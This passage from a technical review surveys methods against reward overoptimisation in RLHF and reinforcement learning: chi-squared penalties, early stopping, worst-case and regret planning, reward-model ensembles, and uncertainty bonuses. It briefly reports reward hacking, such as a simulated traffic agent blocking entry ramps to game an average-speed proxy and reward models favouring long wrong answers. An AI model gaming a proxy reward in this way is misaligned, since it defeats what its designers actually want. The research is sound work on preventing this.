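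Their training method, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a multiple of log(π / π_ref) as the reward of a response. χPO uses a multiple of

π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref)

The extra term provides the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm retains a KL penalty, which keeps every response's probability above zero so that the method can recover a reward from that probability.

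The guarantee is limited by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, because comparisons provide little information about reward differences so large that the same answer nearly always wins. The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. This coverage is unknown, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose β from data.

A developer can also apply the penalty without training. Huang, Block and colleagues use rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability based on how much more likely it is under the penalised policy than under the reference policy. The target policy is fixed, so drawing more candidates need not mean optimising harder, as it does with best-of-N.

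### Penalties on actions and penalties on visits

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up over many steps and lead to very different situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a system that controls insulin for people with diabetes in *Correlated Proxies*. Its learned policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the starting policy, but over time glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the change in each action would stay small, so they instead penalise the change in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there.

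They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation ρ over the starting policy's behaviour. If we measure each gain in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(2χ²))

where the chi-squared divergence compares the two policies' visits. For example, if ρ is 0.8 and √(2χ²) is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. When the right-hand side is negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

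Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin control, and on a language model. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Without a penalty, the agent's cars blocked the entry ramps to keep traffic on the motorway moving. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

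| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
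| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Every penalty was far better than none. Penalising visits instead of actions made a large difference for insulin, but switching from KL to chi-squared made only a small difference in every column. For a language model that gives one response, penalising visits is the same as penalising actions, and chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

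Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each penalty at its best strength, which they chose using the true reward. A developer without access to the true reward might do worse. Penalising visits is also harder because nobody can calculate the divergence directly in a large environment, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

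### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Another approach is to stop optimising before the true reward could start to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected visit counts. Because total reward is a weighted sum of visits, a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The available policies form a shape with flat faces and sharp corners.

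Optimisation starts inside the shape and moves in the direction of the learned reward. If the angle between the learned and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the shape, it must turn to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose two visit counts, x and y, can each range from 0 to 1. The learned reward is x + 0.2y and the true reward is x − 0.5y, so the angle between them is about 38 degrees. Starting from zero, the path reaches the edge of the square at x = 1 and y = 0.2, then follows the edge to x = 1 and y = 1. Along this edge, the learned reward rises from 1.04 to 1.2, but the true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

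The agent doesn't know the true reward, but it may know that the angle is at most θ. The rule is to stop when

gain in learned reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the highest possible rate

If the path makes an angle φ with the learned reward, the learned reward rises along it at cos φ times the highest possible rate. The true reward could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the path, so it can fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. In the example, cos φ is 0.2 along the edge and sin θ is 0.61, so the agent stops at the corner of its path, where the true reward is 0.9.

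The same caution is wasteful if the true reward is x + 0.9y, which is also within 38 degrees of the learned reward. The agent still stops at a true reward of about 1.2, although continuing would have raised it to 1.9.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests on small simulated problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Early stopping is therefore most useful where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

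The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer assumed, the agent may end up no better than if it had never stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. They also suggest that an agent could gather more information about the reward when it reaches the stopping point, then continue with a smaller θ.

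## Planning with a penalty for uncertainty

A penalty on distance treats all unusual responses alike, even if the learned reward is accurate for some of them and badly wrong for others. An agent that holds a belief about the reward can instead lower its estimates only where that belief is broad. The averaging theorem gives no reason to do this when the belief is sound. There is still reason to do it, because beliefs from trained models are often unsound and because people may care more about avoiding a bad result than about the average.

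### A written reward as evidence

The robot that had never encountered lava needs a belief about lava before it can be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain one by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the maps the designer had in mind. They assume that the probability of a designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

e^(c × true reward of the behaviour it produces on the training maps)

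where c describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the true reward. The weight on lava doesn't affect this probability, so the belief about that weight stays as broad as the prior. An exact calculation would have to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation is to pretend that the robot has watched c demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps.

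The same inference helps with misleading measurements. Suppose two sensors agree about every square on the training maps, but on new maps one mistakes lava for the target. Rewards based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot considers them equally likely. A cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

To be cautious, the robot samples possible rewards from its belief and picks the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. In simulated tests on maps that were 5 per cent lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when the designer had defined the reward using a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, so the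 tests don't show how well the assumed errors match the errors people make.

The robot can look for the worst case over a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar kinds of ground, worth 5 and −5 under one sampled reward and −5 and 5 under another. The whole path is worth 0 under both, but a robot that takes the lowest reward at each step values it at −10. The step-by-step version was still much more reliable in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the robot had only a small sample of rewards, and no single one was likely to assign low values to every dangerous kind of ground.

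### Why worst-case planning needs a baseline

Adding a constant to one possible reward function doesn't affect which action has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. In the earlier example, A is worth 10 under the first function and −20 under the second, while B is worth 4 and 3, so a worst-case planner takes B. If we add 30 to both rewards under the second function, A is worth 10 under either function and B is worth 4 or 33. The planner now takes A, although A is still 23 worse than B under the second function. These constants should not affect the decision, because comparisons between answers can't determine them.

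The planner therefore has to measure each reward against a baseline. Suppose we shift each function so that B is worth 0. Then A is worth 6 or −23, and the planner takes B. If we make A worth 0 instead, B is worth −6 or 23, and the planner takes A. The planner always takes the baseline action unless the other is better under every function, so the baseline should be safe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The first sets the value of the robot's starting position to 0 under every reward function, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. The second sets the value of the average behaviour from training to 0, so the robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The third adjusts for how much reward each function makes available. The second baseline worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and the researchers expect the best choice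 to depend on the situation.

An agent can also compare each action with the best one available under the same reward function. The shortfall is called regret. A has a regret of 0 under one function and 23 under the other, while B has regrets of 6 and 0, so an agent that minimises its largest possible regret takes B. Adding a constant to either function doesn't change these regrets.

### From several reward models to one score

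For a language model, developers often approximate a belief with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained separately on the same kind of data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe three ways to combine the scores, from earlier work by Thomas Coste and others:

- take the mean
- take the lowest score
- subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean

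Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is also common, and gives a lower confidence bound. Whichever rule the agent uses, it still plans with a single score for each response. It can therefore use ordinary training methods, but it has no more reason to ask questions than an agent that uses the mean.

Coste and others used ensembles of three to ten models and found that the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and others reached similar conclusions for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but found that models in an ensemble can share failures. Taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members were too alike.

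Hahami and colleagues show that one formula connects all three rules. Let p be the agent's belief about the reward r of a response. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with any other distribution Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence between them. The agent values the response at

lowest value over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

We can solve this in the same way as the problem of finding the best policy under a KL penalty. Let

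Q* = p × e^(−r/β) / Z, where Z = average of e^(−r/β) under p

Taking logarithms and substituting for r turns the expression in brackets into

β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β × log Z

The opponent does best by choosing Q*, so the effective reward is

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

If β is large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the belief much, and the effective reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent moves all the probability to the worst case, and the effective reward approaches the lowest possible reward. If the belief is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule. For other beliefs, this is a good approximation only when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards.

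Suppose eight of the ten models in an ensemble score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Weight the opponent gives to the two low scores | Effective reward | Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 1, the approximation isn't cautious enough, because it ignores that the disagreement is all on the low side. When β is below 0.4, it falls below −2, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five models. The exact formula at least stays between the lowest score and the mean, so it seems the better choice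 when β is small.

The paper also suggests using the same β for the opponent and for the KL penalty on the policy, which gives developers one less setting to choose. This has some appeal, because a policy with a weaker penalty moves further and needs more caution. But the derivation doesn't require the two values to be equal, and the paper reports no experiments that test the suggestion.

### Why a Bayesian derivation rewards uncertainty

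Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward in a different way, and this one is higher for uncertain responses. They imagine that each response either succeeds or fails, and that it succeeds with probability e^(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. The new policy consists of the reference policy's successful responses. When the rewards are known, this is the same as the best policy under a KL penalty. When they are uncertain, the chance of success is an average over the belief, and the effective reward becomes

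β × log(average of e^(r/β))

This value is never lower than the mean. For the ensemble above, it is 1.78 at β = 1. If 2 is the highest possible reward, the uncertain response succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while a response certain to be worth 1.2 succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Both have a mean reward of 1.2, but looking only at successes favours the uncertain one.

By the averaging theorem, an agent that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty should use the mean reward, with no added bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Such a bonus comes from selecting successful responses, and such a penalty from planning against an imagined opponent.

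### Caution in best-of-N

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adds a penalty to best-of-N without training an ensemble. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The network's error tends to be larger for unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per question. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

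| Test and number of candidates | Reward model | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best number | 79.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K, 512 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, best number | 11.5 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| MATH-500, 512 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, best number | 17.3 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, 512 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty reduced overoptimisation. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy at 512 candidates by almost 10 percentage points and also raised peak accuracy. Accuracy still fell by 1.5 points from that peak, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with the number of candidates.

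On the other two tests, the best method was to choose the most typical response and ignore the reward model. The penalty helped there, but optimising the learned reward did not, as in some of the robot planner's tasks. A developer would need correct answers to some of the new questions to find this out.

Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty lowered it to 996th place. The response selected using the penalty was correct and in the right format. A penalty for unusual responses could work less well on tasks where a good answer has to be unusual.

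The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. When the small network learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 75 per cent on GSM8K. Larger versions of the small network had about half the training error but gave slightly worse results, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

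### Caution during training

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data and found that the models' scores for a single response varied widely. They multiply each response's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its score, so the policy changes less where the scores are unreliable.

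To measure how consistent the results were, 80 policies were trained with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the adjusted one for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. Average true reward was almost the same under both penalties, but the adjusted one lowered the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference policy in all seven combinations. With GPT-2 and the ensemble of ten, the share fell from 29 to 5 per cent. The drop varied among the other six, for example from 36 to 7 per cent in one and from 48 to 41 per cent in another. The adjusted penalty is therefore useful to a developer who will train only one policy and wants to avoid a bad result.

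Those six combinations were an easy test. A language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was the middle of the range. The errors therefore averaged zero for every response, and the agent had access to their size. The result with GPT-2 is better evidence because a separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward.

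Banerjee and colleagues also give a formula for the best policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward / (β × variance)). This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every reward changes the resulting policy even though the problem is the same. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, have equal estimated rewards, and have variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the formula gives the more certain response a probability of 68 per cent if both rewards are 1, but 32 per cent if both are −1. Solving the problem directly gives 74 per cent in both cases. The experiments didn't use the formula, so the error doesn't affect them.

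Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each score. They then adjust the ranges on separate data until they contain the correct score about 90 per cent of the time. During policy training, each response's influence is multiplied by

variance of true rewards / (variance of true rewards + variance of the error)

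This is the shrinkage factor from the discussion of the optimizer's curse, so the method is more like correcting the estimate towards the posterior mean than adding an extra margin of caution.

Scores with narrower ranges were more reliable. On the half of the test examples with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54 per cent of the variation in one set of human ratings, compared with 36 per cent for an ordinary model on a random half. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no results from training a policy. They also acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to adjust them, which is when accurate ranges would matter most.

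Minimising worst-case regret may avoid some of the excessive caution of maximising worst-case reward. Suppose three responses have learned scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the errors in these scores add up to at most 1. The policy with the best worst-case reward ignores the ranking and chooses each response a third of the time. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses them about 57, 37 and 7 per cent of the time.

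In the study mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues found that maximising the worst plausible reward did worse than trusting the estimate. They also developed a regret method for language models, one version of which reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the best method that trusted the estimate. In that version, the assumed size of the errors grew as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The comparison suggests that the worst-case method did poorly because of how it used uncertainty, so its result doesn't show that considering uncertainty is a mistake.

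### A claim that conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution at one stage of training can cause harm at the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of comparisons, using DPO with three strengths of penalty for leaving the reference policy. They then optimised each resulting model against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the learned reward had grown by more than accuracy. It was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

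"Conservative" here means staying close to the reference policy, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty for uncertainty. It is also weak evidence for the claim it does test, because Sahoo and colleagues report one run per penalty, and three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. They also strengthened the second-stage penalty along with the first, so we can't attribute the difference to the first stage alone.

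The measure of damage is also questionable. For most of each run, true accuracy had grown more than the learned reward. In one run the gap in growth reached about −3 million, which could happen if the measure divided by a starting accuracy of zero.

The variety of responses was almost the same in all three models, and the proof in the appendix implies that a stronger penalty increases variety. This counts against the proposed explanation that a strong penalty makes the model's responses less varied and so leads the optimiser to the reward models' mistakes sooner. The ensemble did disagree slightly more about the more conservative models' responses. It is still reasonable to check whether a conservative starting point is safe to optimise further, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer a less conservative one.

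### Shared mistakes and missed opportunities

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The models' scores then have a spread of about 0.5, but the average of ten models is typically wrong by about 1. Adding more models reduces only the individual part of the average's error. The robot planner's scorers had this problem.

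Increasing the penalty for disagreement can't correct an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero however heavily it is weighted. A heavier weight would lower the scores of responses the models disagree about, making the overrated one look better by comparison.

Caution can also forgo reward when the models' uncertainty is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth 100 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. A worst-case planner leaves it alone, giving up an average gain of 89.9 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Such caution makes sense only if the possible loss is very large or irreversible, and in that case a direct limit on harm is more suitable than a penalty on everything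 unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to do better by using their uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Optimism while collecting labels

An agent that is still collecting labels has good reason to seek out the uncertain options it should avoid in deployment. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 1, give or take 0.1, and another has an estimated reward of 0.8, give or take 1. In deployment, a cautious agent subtracts the uncertainty, compares 0.9 with −0.2, and gives the first response. An optimistic agent choosing which response to have people judge adds the uncertainty, compares 1.1 with 1.8, and asks about the second. If the second response turns out to be bad, the label corrects the estimate. A cautious agent would never ask about the second response. Optimism is suitable only when the agent can try things without causing lasting harm.

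*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on simulated robot arms. While labels are available, the planner adds a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the physics and the long-term value of a plan. It also requests comparisons between pieces of behaviour with high estimated rewards and high uncertainty. When the labels run out, the robot switches to a learned policy without the bonus.

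Across ten tasks, the average success rate over the course of training was 76 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the same system without optimism. The difference was large for opening a drawer (78 against 44 per cent) and negligible for unlocking a door (86 against 85 per cent). All the labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human mistakes.

Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered average success by less than 1 percentage point, while removing the bonus for uncertainty about the physics lowered it by about 6 points. Replacing the optimistic choice of comparisons lowered it by about 7 points. For learning the reward, then, which behaviour the robot asked about mattered more than whether it sought out uncertain rewards while acting.
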